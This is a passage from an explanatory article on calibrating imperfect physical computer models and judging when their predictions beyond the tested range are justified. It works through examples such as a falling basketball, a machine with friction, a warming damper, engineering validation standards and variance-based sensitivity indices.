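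Portone and colleagues also point out that a correction term added to a model's output cannot correct a quantity that nobody has measured. Correcting the basketball's fall time, for instance, does not correct its predicted impact speed. Andrés Arcones, Paul and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with concrete beams in *Bayesian Tendon Breakage Localization under Model Uncertainty Using Distributed Fiber Optic Sensors*. They can break the steel tendons inside a beam in the laboratory but not in a working bridge, and a discrepancy learned on the laboratory beam does not carry over to another structure. Both groups prefer to place corrections inside the model's equations.

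### Why data cannot separate the two

Adding δ stops the calibration from treating the model as perfect, but it creates another problem, because for any value of the parameter some discrepancy makes the sum exactly right. The table shows this for the basketball with three values of g. Each cell contains the model's time plus the discrepancy, in seconds.

| Height | True time | g = 9.81 | g = 9.1 | g = 8.5 |
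|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.48 | 1.43 + 0.05 | 1.48 + 0.00 | 1.53 − 0.05 |
| 20 m | 2.17 | 2.02 + 0.15 | 2.10 + 0.07 | 2.17 + 0.00 |
| 60 m | 4.29 | 3.50 + 0.79 | 3.63 + 0.66 | 3.76 + 0.53 |

All three columns reproduce the true times, so no number of drops from these heights could distinguish between them. Statisticians say that the parameter and the discrepancy are confounded, or that the parameter is not identifiable. O'Hagan explains in the slides *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015) that even unlimited data would show exactly how the real system behaves within the tested range but still leave the parameter undetermined.

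The estimate of g then depends on the prior. A Gaussian process with a mean of zero favours small discrepancies that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Drag always lengthens the fall, so with the true g every discrepancy is positive. A lower g makes the discrepancies smaller, so the prior favours it and the estimate remains biased.

In large engineering models, the choice of estimation method can matter as much as the data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes PREMIUM, an international exercise on the flooding of an overheated reactor core with cooling water. Participants from sixteen institutions estimated the uncertainty of their models' parameters from one German set of experiments, then predicted the results of a French set without seeing them. Their estimates varied widely between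 simulation codes and methods, which the survey attributes mainly to the lack of an agreed procedure.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested the remedy on a problem with a known answer. An imaginary machine turns effort x into work y. In the ideal model y = bx, where b is the efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and its output is

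y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

The loss is negligible at small efforts and reaches 23% at x = 6. Because the model omits friction, a plain fit underestimates the efficiency. O'Hagan's slides give the following estimates and standard deviations for the analysis without a discrepancy term.

| Efforts tested | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
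| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

The estimate depends on the range of efforts, just as the fitted g depends on the height of the drop. For efforts from 2 to 6, the estimate is about 5 standard deviations from the true efficiency with 11 measurements and 17 with 91. The model also mispredicts the work. When fitted to efforts between 0.1 and 4, it predicts too little at x = 1.5 and about 13% too much at x = 6.

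Adding a vague discrepancy, a Gaussian process with an average of zero and no further information, makes the prediction at x = 1.5 accurate, and it improves with more data. The range of plausible efficiencies becomes much wider and no longer gets worse as measurements accumulate, but it still misses 0.65. At x = 6, beyond data that end at 4, more measurements do not improve the prediction. O'Hagan considers it acceptable there, but it gets worse at larger efforts.

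The third analysis uses what an engineer would know about friction. It requires the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to have zero slope there, and to be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The first two conditions matter most for the efficiency because they make b account for the slope of the data near the origin, which is how an engineer would define efficiency. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan conclude that only meaningful prior information like this can resolve the confounding.

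The four conditions are not enough for extrapolation, because they all concern efforts of 1.5 or less and don't give a value for the friction at an effort of 6. To make predictions at that effort, the analyst would have to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

### Assuming that the errors average to zero

A reply to this pessimism comes from Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. They argue that a method that recovers the real parameter values can extrapolate, and they offer a way to recover them. For each test condition x they run the computer model with many trial values of the parameter θ and subtract each result from the measurement. They then divide the difference, apart from noise, into three parts:

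δ(x, θ) = α(x) + s(x)(θ − θ*) + r(x, θ)

Here θ* is the real parameter value and α is the discrepancy that remains when the model uses it. The middle term approximates the error from using a wrong value as proportional to that value's distance from θ*. The last term, r, which an earlier version of the method lacked, covers the rest of that error. The method models the unknown functions as Gaussian processes and estimates everything together with a sampling program.

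This division removes the confounding only if the analyst also requires the average of α over the tested range to equal a number chosen in advance. (With two parameters, the analyst fixes the average in two parts of the range.) Unless there is better information, Li and Xiong set the average to zero, which assumes that the real parameter value is the one at which the model's errors cancel out on average across the tests.

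So the method supplies by default the prior information that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan thought necessary, and the default can be wrong. Assuming that the errors average to zero suits missing physics that pushes the result up in some tests and down in others. But friction always reduces the machine's output, and drag also has a consistent direction. For the machine, requiring the errors to average to zero for efforts from 0 to 4 gives an efficiency of 0.575, hardly better than the plain fit's 0.565 and still far from the true value of 0.65.

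The first simulated test is of this favourable kind. The true system is 2.5x + sin(2πx), the real parameter value is 2.5, and the average discrepancy is zero between x = 0 and x = 1, where the data lie. With 61 measurements, the typical error in the parameter is about 0.01 for Li and Xiong's method, 0.5 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's, and 0.8 for L₂ calibration, which uses the value that brings the model closest to reality over the tested range. Li and Xiong then predict from x = −1 to x = 2. Outside the range of the data, their method follows the true curve more closely than L₂ calibration, the only other method in that comparison.

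The parameter estimates may be less accurate elsewhere. With only 11 measurements, the typical error is also about 0.01. But each measurement has a random error of 0.1, so the constraint alone could locate the parameter only to within about 0.06, which is what the earlier version of the method achieves. In another test, Li and Xiong impose wrong values for the average discrepancy. Their equations imply that one of these should move the estimate from 2 to about 1.3, but it stays near 2. Li and Xiong present this as robustness, though it also suggests that the estimate depends on something besides the measurements and the constraint. In every simulated example, the real value is exactly at the midpoint of the range that the method searches, so a method that tended towards the middle would look very accurate. A test with the real value near one end of the range would show whether the method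 does this.

The right parameter value also doesn't guarantee a better extrapolation. In the first test, the missing part is a wave of constant height on a steadily rising line, so a correct slope keeps the prediction roughly right at any distance. Even so, at x = 1.75 the model with the right parameter gives 4.1, while the true value is 3.4. When the missing effect grows, the true parameter value can predict worse than the fitted one. For the 100 m drop, the true g predicts 4.5 s and the wrongly fitted g predicts 4.7 s, which is slightly closer to the actual 6.2 s. For the simple machine at x = 6, the true efficiency gives 3.9 units of work, the value fitted to efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives 3.4, and the machine delivers 3.0. The fitted values partly compensate for the missing drag or friction, and this still helps outside the fitted range.

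Li and Xiong's industrial example is therefore the more interesting evidence, because nobody designed its discrepancy to average to zero. It models the layered mirrors in machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Heat makes the layers diffuse into one another, which reduces the mirrors' reflectance. The computer model has two unknown parameters, one for the strength of the barrier between layers and one for the sensitivity of diffusion to temperature. It leaves out several known effects, including growing roughness and sudden structural changes as stress is released. Li and Xiong fitted five methods to samples heated to 400 degrees or less, then predicted the reflectance of samples heated to between 400 and 500 degrees.

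| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Xiong's method | 0.011 | 100% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Li and Xiong's method without r | 0.028 | 100% |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan's method | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |

Their method had less than half the error of any other. The version without r uses the same zero-average constraint and did much worse, so the constraint alone does not explain the success. Nobody knows the real parameter values, so we can't check whether the method found them or whether the discrepancy did average to zero. The company that supplied the data required changes to the raw values before publication, which weakens the example as evidence about actual mirrors.

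Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left the two parameters almost undetermined and had nearly three times the new method's error, but its intervals contained almost all the measurements. Bayesian projected calibration, which is related to L₂ calibration, gave sharply defined parameter values, but its intervals contained none of the measurements.

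## The tested range of a model and when prediction beyond it is justified

Li and Xiong could check their predictions for the hotter mirrors because somebody had measured those mirrors too. More often, engineers need a prediction because nobody can make the measurement. They must then judge whether the model will still be accurate from how closely the tests resemble the planned use and from what they know about why the model makes errors.

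### Tests as points in a space

A model's inputs can be drawn as the axes of a graph, with one axis for each input. For a falling ball, the axes might be the drop height and the ball's radius and density. Each experiment is a point on this graph. The validation domain is the region that the points enclose, and the application domain is the region in which people will use the model. The two may coincide, overlap or lie apart, and any prediction outside the validation domain is an extrapolation.

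The quantity of interest can also differ between the domains. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) uses the example of a Humboldt Glacier model in Greenland. Researchers calibrate the model to the glacier's surface speed in a steady state and validate it against the past decade's changes in the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. They use it to forecast how much mass the glacier will lose or gain by 2100.

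A validated point is one where somebody has measured the model's accuracy, whether the result is good or bad, says William Oberkampf, co-author of the wind tunnel framework, in *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS. He rejects the way engineers often use "validated" to mean that a model has passed a test. The National Research Council likewise finds that declaring a model validated is unjustified without specifying the quantity of interest, the accuracy and the range of conditions.

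Noisy measurements also make a test easier to pass. Romero therefore argues in *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions* that an engineer who relies on such a test must add its experimental uncertainty to every later prediction. By this standard, Romero had seen perhaps hundreds of unjustified claims of using a validated model.

To predict what happens between two tested points, engineers run the model for the new conditions rather than interpolating the measurements, and assume that its error is similar to the errors at the nearby points. Oberkampf suggests interpolating the error rather than treating it as constant, because a model's simplifying assumptions hold better in some conditions than in others. For example, the gravity-only model of the basketball is wrong by 0.05 s at 10 m and 0.79 s at 60 m. A straight line between these values gives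 an error of 0.49 s at 40 m, compared with the true error of 0.42 s.

This works because the effect of drag grows smoothly with height. If the flow around an object changed abruptly between two tests, the model could be accurate at both and badly wrong between them. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) proposes testing a model's agreement with reality over the whole input region and then over chosen parts of it, because a model can be adequate overall and still fail in one part.

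### The softball

The National Research Council illustrates extrapolation with a hypothetical experiment. Experimenters drop a basketball and a baseball from 20, 40 and 60 m, and a bowling ball from six heights between 10 and 60 m. They use the twelve measured times to fit the two unknown constants in a model that includes drag: the strength of gravity and a single drag coefficient. They want to predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 m. This requires extrapolating in both height and type of ball, because the experiment included no drops from above 60 m and no softballs.

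Engineers can disagree about how far the model applies. A cautious engineer might trust it only for the three tested balls between 10 and 60 m, which rules out a softball even at 40 m. A more liberal one might accept any ball that falls inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls on a graph of radius against density. The committee says the softball is arguably inside this triangle.

A calculation with standard ball sizes and weights shows how much such judgements depend on the choice of axes. It uses the earlier formulas and assumes a drag coefficient of 0.5 for every ball.

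| Drop | Radius | Density | Radius × density | Final speed | Time added by drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, 60 m | 12 cm | 86 kg/m³ | 10 kg/m² | 20 m/s | 0.79 s |
| Baseball, 60 m | 3.7 cm | 690 kg/m³ | 25 kg/m² | 27 m/s | 0.32 s |
| Bowling ball, 60 m | 11 cm | 1,260 kg/m³ | 138 kg/m² | 33 m/s | 0.06 s |
| Softball, 100 m | 4.9 cm | 400 kg/m³ | 19 kg/m² | 28 m/s | 0.90 s |

With these figures the softball is outside the triangle, because a ball of its radius would need a density of about 600 kg/m³ to be inside. But radius and density affect the fall only through their product, and the softball's product is between the basketball's and the baseball's. A drop from 100 m is also far outside the tested range of heights, but drag depends on speed, and the softball never goes as fast as the bowling ball did in the tests.

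The bowling ball is still weak evidence about drag. Drag adds only 0.06 s to its fall, less than the timing error of 0.1 s, so even a badly wrong drag coefficient would be hard to detect. The baseball is a more informative test because it reached almost the softball's speed and drag lengthened its fall by three times the timing error.

The softball's surface, with its raised seams, also affects its drag coefficient. An engineer can vary the density in the model to see how much it matters, but the model has no input for smoothness. The committee similarly asks whether a rubber basketball falls like a leather one. Without more experiments, engineers have to answer such questions by expert judgement. In this case more experiments would be cheap, since a few softball drops from the 60 m tower would show whether its drag coefficient was unusual.

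### Many inputs

A falling ball has few inputs, but an engineering model may have dozens. If a model has ten inputs and the tests cover 90% of the range of each, they cover 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the input space. With 50 inputs, they cover 0.5%. To cover 90% of the space with 50 inputs, the tests would have to span 99.8% of every range.

Even these figures overstate coverage, because they count everything between the extremes as covered. Testing every combination of high and low values takes 1,024 experiments for ten inputs and about a million billion for 50. With 50 or fewer experiments in a 50-dimensional space, the points enclose no volume, so almost every new prediction is an extrapolation in the geometric sense.

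However, the calculation assumes that every input matters and that every combination is equally likely to occur. The output usually depends mainly on a few inputs, or on a few combinations such as radius times density. Engineers who know the equations can ignore the other inputs if they know that those inputs also have little effect in the application domain. Air density makes almost no difference to a bowling ball dropped from 10 m, but it matters for a basketball dropped from 100 m.

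### How near is near enough?

When asked in the NAFEMS interview how to judge whether a prediction is close enough to the tests, Oberkampf asks what "close" means in a space with many dimensions. In 2012 the National Research Council called a rigorous definition of nearness an unsolved problem and found no established mathematics for drawing the boundary of a model's domain. Romero had suggested in 2005 that a model extrapolates well if engineers rarely need to recalibrate it as conditions change. The gravity-only model does badly by this criterion because its fitted g changes with the height of the drop. But Romero knew of no method for measuring the rate of recalibration and comparing it with the length of an extrapolation.

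Researchers have since developed partial measures. Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest (2023), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest*, calculate how strongly the model's output responds to each input, then choose the feasible experiment whose pattern of responses best matches the prediction's.

The first example is predicting the maximum height of a 0.05 kg ball fired straight up at 100 m/s. The model assumes that drag is proportional to speed, which makes the drag far too weak at such speeds. A more detailed simulation stands in for reality. The laboratory can fire only larger and heavier balls. Engineers often choose a test by matching the Reynolds number, which combines size, speed, density and viscosity and is used to compare flows. A 2.5 kg ball fired at 20 m/s has the same Reynolds number as the 0.05 kg ball, and the model predicts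 its height to within 0.5 m. But the model's prediction for the 0.05 kg ball is wrong by between 80 and 110 m.

The test doesn't expose the model's flaw because matching the Reynolds number reproduces the drag force but not its size relative to the ball's weight. The force at launch is about 0.2 N in both cases, which is roughly 45% of the light ball's weight but only 1% of the heavy ball's. The method of Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues instead selects a 1 kg ball, 10 cm across, fired at 100 m/s. In this test the model's error is between 280 and 310 m, so nobody would accept the model. The exact size of this error is unreliable because the test starts at a Reynolds number of about 670,000 and the simulation's drag formula applies only below 200,000. Any realistic amount of drag would still produce an error large enough to reveal the flaw.

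The best test also depends on the quantity of interest. In their second example, a model of pollution in a river, the best place to release a trial dose depends on which part of the river engineers want to make a prediction about.

The method calculates the responses from the model under test, so it cannot account for an input that the model lacks, such as the softball's seams. It also provides no threshold beyond which a prediction is too far from the test, although Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues advise caution when the patterns differ greatly.

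Other fields do use thresholds. Scientists who map soil or vegetation from scattered samples often estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They repeatedly fit the model without some of the samples and predict the ones left out. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes an "area of applicability", the places that differ from the fitting data no more than the left-out samples did. This rule is practical, but the boundary depends on how the scientists choose which samples to leave out. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) lists several competing ways to define such a boundary, based on distance from the data, the distribution of the data or expert judgement.

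Modelers can also reserve some tests outside the fitted range and measure how fast the errors grow. *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this for a simplified model of a power cycle that uses helium and xenon gas. The errors generally grew with distance from the fitted range, but accuracy also depended on whether the new conditions stayed within the same physical regime. A curve fitted to the errors in one regime may therefore be unreliable in another, which is also the weakness of the line that Roy and Oberkampf fitted to three laminar tests.

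The problem the committee described is still open. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), a review of the field, lists methods for reliably widening the stated uncertainty outside the calibrated range as future work.

### Conditions for a justified extrapolation

A physical model usually combines laws that nobody doubts in the conditions concerned, such as the conservation of energy, with cruder sub-models for things like friction or the strength of a material. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) argue that extrapolation beyond the tested range can be justified when engineers know which sub-models are weak, represent the error inside those sub-models, and have tests that exercise the same weaknesses as the prediction.

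The trusted physical laws in a model provide most of the justification for predicting beyond its tested range. Hills and Dowding (2005), in *Statistical Validation of Engineering and Scientific Models*, contrast these laws with curves that analysts fit to data without any physical theory. A fitted curve gives no reason to expect the same trend beyond the data, whereas engineers fully expect the laws of thermodynamics to hold in a new machine.

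Oliver and colleagues also require that engineers use each sub-model only within the range where they have calibrated and tested it. The whole model can still extrapolate, because a sub-model has its own inputs. The inputs to a model of a building include its layout and loads, but the sub-model for the steel's stiffness depends only on local conditions, such as the metal's stretch and temperature. A new building design can therefore be outside the whole model's tested range while every piece of steel stays within the range of laboratory tests. Similarly, the softball's fall from 100 m is outside the range of tested heights, but its speed stays within the tested range.

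A prediction can still go beyond the sub-model's own range. *Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026) trains a neural network as a sub-model for turbulence and to estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. The estimated uncertainty matched the errors well for the kinds of flow in the training data. For a passage shape that the researchers had withheld from training, the errors rose substantially and the estimated uncertainty was far too small to cover them.

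Engineers calculate how sensitive the prediction and the measurements are to each sub-model, to check whether the tests would reveal the errors that matter for the prediction. If the prediction depends strongly on a sub-model that hardly affects any of the measurements, as drag hardly affects the bowling ball, agreement with those measurements does not support the prediction.

### A damper that warms up

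Oliver and colleagues demonstrate their procedure on a mass that bounces on a spring while a damper, a device filled with fluid, slows it down. The equation of motion is

ma = −kx − cv

where m is the mass, x its position, v its velocity and a its acceleration. The stiffness of the spring is k and the damping coefficient is c. Newton's second law is the trusted theory, and the expressions for the two forces are sub-models. In the simulated system that supplies the data, the fluid warms up as it absorbs energy, and c falls from 1 at 20 degrees to 0.82 at 25. The analyst's model treats c as constant.

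The analyst has position measurements taken every second for masses of 1 and 2, and wants to predict the maximum speed of a mass of 5 released from x = 4. Nobody has measured a speed or tested a mass of 5, so whether the analyst can justify the prediction depends on what else the analyst knows.

Suppose first that the analyst believes the model is correct and only k and c are uncertain. Fitting them to the data for the mass of 1 gives k ≈ 2.95, close to the true value of 3, and c ≈ 0.8. But at three of the measurement times, a measurement as unlikely as the actual one would have a probability of about one in a million or less under the model and its stated uncertainty. Although the errors are small, Oliver and colleagues reject this version of the model because the analyst cannot explain them and so cannot say how large they would be for a heavier mass.

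An analyst who suspects the damper but doesn't know what is wrong with it is hardly better off. A wide enough range of values for c will cover the measurements, but the analyst has no reason to think the same range would be right for a mass of 5.

The situation changes if the analyst notices that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the fluid should warm less and the damping coefficient c should vary less. The variation in c needed to explain the data for the mass of 1 should therefore be more than enough for the mass of 5. The analyst replaces the constant c with a probability distribution and fits its width to the data for the mass of 1. The model is then consistent with every measurement for the masses of 1 and 2. To check the explanation, the analyst fits the model again to the data for the mass of 2 alone. The standard deviation of c falls from 0.041 to 0.023,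 as it should if the damper warms less. For the mass of 5, the model's predicted range contains the true maximum speed.

This extrapolation is fairly easy. By the standard formula for a damped spring, the maximum speed for the mass of 5 is 2.66 if c is 0.8 and 2.61 if c is 0.9, so a 12% change in damping changes the answer by less than 2%. The rejected model would probably have come close too, but knowing about the heat gives the analyst a reason to expect a small error and a second set of data to check that reason against.

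### Why the correction belongs inside the model

Portone and colleagues object that output corrections cannot correct an unmeasured quantity, and this objection applies to the damper. The analyst can use the data to determine a correction to the positions, but has no measured speeds from which to estimate or test a correction to the maximum speed. The analyst could derive a speed correction from how the position correction changes over time, but only for the masses of 1 and 2. That correction contains no information about how to adjust it for a mass of 5.

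An uncertain c, by contrast, is part of the equation of motion, so it affects both the calculated positions and the calculated speed of any mass. The analyst can compare the positions with data, and what they learn about c from that comparison also applies to the speed.

Output corrections also tend to extrapolate badly when engineers can measure the quantity being corrected. In another version of the ball example, the National Research Council leaves drag out of the model and adds a correction proportional to height to the predicted fall time. For the basketball, the best fit to the drops from 20, 40 and 60 m is about 0.012 s per metre, which brings the predicted times for all three drops within the timing error. At 100 m, the corrected time is 5.7 s but the true time is 6.2 s. The formula also implies that the ball is then falling at about 29 m/s, although drag has held it to 21 m/s. If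 the equation of motion includes a drag term, the model predicts that the ball stops accelerating, without further adjustment.

An output correction does work in some cases. The committee describes a study of a car's suspension in which engineers drove a test vehicle seven times over a track with potholes and compared the measured loads with a simulation. They then predicted the loads on a new type of vehicle by assuming that the simulation would be wrong by the same proportion. When they later drove the new vehicle over the track, the corrected predictions were considerably more accurate than the simulation alone. The engineers had measured the same quantity they wanted to predict, and the two vehicles were similar enough to share the same basic computer model.

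Putting the correction inside the model is no guarantee either. Morrison (2019), in *Embedded discrepancy operators in reduced models of interacting species*, notes that engineers can make an embedded correction obey physical laws and fit it to many different experiments at once. But Morrison adds that only making the existing parameters random, as in the damper example, cannot represent every kind of missing physics. The National Research Council warns that an embedded correction can be just as hard to separate from the model's other parameters as one added to the output.

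The procedure's most serious limitation is that it depends on knowing where the model is weak. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect the problem if the prediction is sensitive to an unrecognized effect and the measurements are not. Someone who had tested the gravity-only model at 10 m and had never heard of drag would be in this position.

### From components to the full system

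Testing at several levels of complexity helps protect against unrecognized effects. Engineers often picture these tests as a pyramid. The bottom level consists of many cheap experiments, each on one material or physical process, which provide the data to calibrate the sub-models. Experiments at higher levels combine several processes, cost more, and are harder to control. The top level has only a few tests of the complete system, or none.

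The National Research Council describes how a research centre at the University of Texas applied this to a space capsule returning to Earth. The quantity of interest is how fast the capsule's heat shield burns away at the moment of greatest heating. No laboratory can reproduce those conditions, and flight tests cost too much to repeat for every possible path through the atmosphere. The researchers therefore tested their sub-models for turbulence, radiation, chemistry and the shield material separately. A turbulence experiment does not burn away a heat shield, so they judged the turbulence sub-model by how well it predicted the heat that the flow delivers to a wall, which drives the burning.

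Component tests cannot show whether the parts interact as the model assumes. In the capsule, hot gas erodes the shield, and material from the shield may change the gas. Only experiments that combine processes can test such interactions, and these experiments are scarce, so the interactions are usually the least tested part of the model. Oliver and colleagues also warn that a sub-model may lack an input that has no effect in simple experiments but matters in the full system. Tests near the top of the pyramid will reveal the omission only if their measurements are sensitive to that sub-model. Tests of the real system are especially valuable because they may reveal effects that nobody thought to include.

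The committee also recommends holdout tests, in which engineers set aside some experiments, predict their results with a stated uncertainty, and then compare the predictions with the measured results. If they set aside the most complex experiments available, the comparison shows how well the model extrapolates from simpler tests to more complex ones, which is some evidence of how well it will extrapolate to the full system.

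### What the standards require

Engineering standards address the gap between tests and use mainly by requiring engineers to state and justify it. V&V 40, ASME's 2018 standard for models of medical devices, centres on the "context of use", a statement of the question the model will help to answer and the role it will play. Engineers must then argue that the conditions and quantities in their validation tests are relevant to that context. Other fields have adopted the idea. *Making Models That Matter* (2026), a guide for biologists that draws on the ASME standard, advises modellers to state the conditions for which they have validated a model and the limits beyond which it should not be used. It notes that a model validated for steady conditions may not be valid for changes over time.

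According to NAFEMS's summary of ASME's standards, engineers must either add uncertainty to a prediction outside the validation domain or run new experiments before they trust it.

NASA developed its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, when engineers had used a damage model far outside its tested range. An early version was already meant to alert decision-makers to any use of a model beyond its limits of operation. The current version, which NASA issued in 2024 and supplemented with a handbook in February 2026, separates the assessment of a model's capability from the assessment of its results in a particular use. A model with an excellent record can therefore receive a poor assessment for one prediction. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the software company Validas, the standard grades the evidence from 0 to 4. The highest grade for validation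 requires all of a model's outputs to agree well with data from the real system across its full operation.

The softball prediction could not reach that grade, because nobody has dropped a softball. An engineer could still defend it by naming the fall time from 100 m as the quantity of interest, stating the accuracy needed and listing the twelve drops. The argument would rest on the baseball, which reached nearly the same speed and fell measurably slower because of drag. The engineer would also have to explain why a softball's surface should give it a similar drag coefficient, or drop a softball to measure the coefficient.

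## Measuring which kind of uncertainty dominates

The case for the softball prediction rests on judgements that drag is an important source of error and that the ball's surface might be one. Engineers would often prefer to calculate how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from the inputs and how much from the form of the model. They could then decide whether to measure the inputs more carefully or work on the equations. Several methods do this calculation, but the result depends heavily on which alternative models the analyst considers and how probable the analyst thinks each one is.

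### Variance as a common scale

Analysts usually compare the two kinds of uncertainty by expressing both as variance, the square of the standard deviation. Variances from independent sources add up when their effects add up, so each source then has a definite share of the total. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, gives the formula for a prediction y when the analyst has a list of possible model forms, S, and a probability for each:

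V(y) = E[V(y | S)] + V(E[y | S])

The term E[V(y | S)] is the variance that would remain if the analyst knew the right form, averaged over the forms. It contains the parametric uncertainty and any random variation in the outcome. The term V(E[y | S]) measures how far apart the forms' average predictions are. An analyst who picks the best-fitting form and discards the others sets this term to zero.

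Suppose an engineer thinks the basketball models with and without drag are equally likely to be right, and knows gravity with a standard deviation of 5%. (Gravity again stands in for a less familiar constant.) For a 10 m drop, the model without drag predicts a fall time of 1.43 s and the model with drag predicts 1.48 s. The variance between the models is the square of half the gap, about 0.0007 s². The uncertainty in gravity adds about 0.0013 s², so model form accounts for roughly 35% of the total variance. For a 100 m drop, model form contributes 0.72 s² and gravity 0.018 s², so model form accounts for more than 97%.

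The share therefore varies between predictions from the same model. It also depends on the engineer's beliefs. If the engineer gives drag only a 10% chance of mattering, the share at 10 m falls to 16%, and if the engineer has never heard of drag, the share is zero at every height. An engineer who follows Roy and Oberkampf in describing lack of knowledge with intervals cannot use this scale, because an interval without probabilities has no defined variance.

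### Treating an assumption as one input

For models with many inputs, engineers calculate Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The index of an input, or of a group of inputs u, is

S_u = V(E[f | X_u]) / V(f)

where f is the model's output and X_u are the values of the inputs in the group. It is the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if somebody found out those values.

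This index can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Learning one of them does not help to predict the product, so each has an index of zero, even though together they determine it completely. Engineers therefore also calculate the total index,

T_u = E[V(f | X_~u)] / V(f)

where X_~u are all the inputs outside the group. This is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if somebody knew everything except the group. In the example it is 1 for each input. If both inputs belong to the same group, S_u is also 1, because a grouped index includes the interactions inside the group.

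Portone and colleagues use grouped indices to compare a doubtful assumption with ordinary inputs. They replace the assumption with a family of alternatives described by a few adjustable parameters, choose parameter ranges that respect the known physics, and treat all these parameters as one group.

To estimate the group's total index, analysts draw two complete random sets of input values. They run the model with one set, then run it again after replacing only the group's values with those from the other set. Half the average squared change in the output, over many such pairs, is the variance the group contributes, and dividing this by the total variance gives the index. The method often needs at least 100,000 runs, which is too many for a slow simulation.

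### A contaminant underground

The main example is water carrying a contaminant through uneven ground, quickly along some paths and slowly along others. Engineers cannot map every path, so they model the average concentration at each distance along the flow. Nobody doubts that mass is conserved, but the averaged equation also contains a term for dispersion (the spreading caused by uneven velocities), which depends on details that the averaging removed.

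In uneven ground, fast streaks of water can carry some of the contaminant far ahead of the rest. The common assumption that dispersion works like ordinary diffusion, in which the spreading at each point depends only on nearby concentrations, can then fail. Portone and colleagues replace this assumption with a fractional derivative, a generalization of the ordinary derivative whose order α need not be a whole number. It gives ordinary diffusion at α = 2, transport without spreading at α = 1, and a long tail downstream for values in between.

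The quantity of interest is the concentration at the outflow, 4 units along, at time 1.5. In the version without calibration data, α is between 1 and 2, with values near 1.5 most likely, and the dispersion strength is between 0.05 and 0.15. The other inputs are the average velocity (±10%), the small-scale diffusion (±20%) and the position of the source (between 0.2 and 1.5).

Since the index might depend on the chosen family, they repeated the calculation with a much more flexible family. The dispersion assumption's first-order index differed by 0.008 on average and its total index by 0.025. Because they had adjusted the second family to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs as the first, these small differences are limited evidence that the choice of family doesn't matter.

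They then calibrated the model with 20 simulated measurements from a single well 1.4 units along, all taken by time 0.2, with random errors of about 1%. The fractional derivative was not flexible enough to represent the uncertainty in this case, so they used a related family with four parameters. Calibration reduced the variance of the predicted outflow concentration from about 0.001 to 0.0003. The dispersion assumption had already mattered more than the other inputs, and after calibration Portone and colleagues consider the others' contribution negligible. They recommend concentrating further measurements and modelling on dispersion.

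These shares are harder to interpret after calibration, which makes the assumption's parameters and the other inputs depend on each other. The indices then no longer divide up the variance, and a total index can exceed 1, as it did when they applied the method to their straight-line example. They reinterpret the total index as the error in the best approximation of the output that ignores the group. This interpretation lets them compare two groups, but not three or more.

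The choice of output explains much of the result. The source was at 0.9 and the average velocity was 1.05, so by time 1.5 the centre of the contaminant had moved to about 2.5. Only the leading tail had reached the outflow at 4, and that tail depends on the form of the dispersion. An engineer predicting the position of the centre would probably find that the average velocity mattered far more. The calibration also gave a wrong position for the source with too little uncertainty, so the small contribution of the other inputs may be an underestimate.

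Portone and colleagues have also applied the method to material burning away in hypersonic flight and to a nuclear waste repository. In their 2024 slides, *Assessing Model Prediction Trustworthiness in the Presence of Model-Form Uncertainty*, Portone, White and Hart use the same indices to check whether a validation test is sensitive to the assumptions that matter for the prediction.

### Ensembles of climate models

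Climate scientists run two kinds of ensemble, or collection of simulations. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, they run one model many times with different plausible values for uncertain constants, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. The spread of the results shows that model's parametric uncertainty. A multi-model ensemble combines models from different research groups that represent clouds, oceans and ice with different equations. The largest multi-model ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP).

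If the multi-model ensemble has the wider spread, the difference gives a rough idea of how much the form of the model matters. The estimate is rough because each research group also chose its own parameter values, so the multi-model spread includes parametric uncertainty too.

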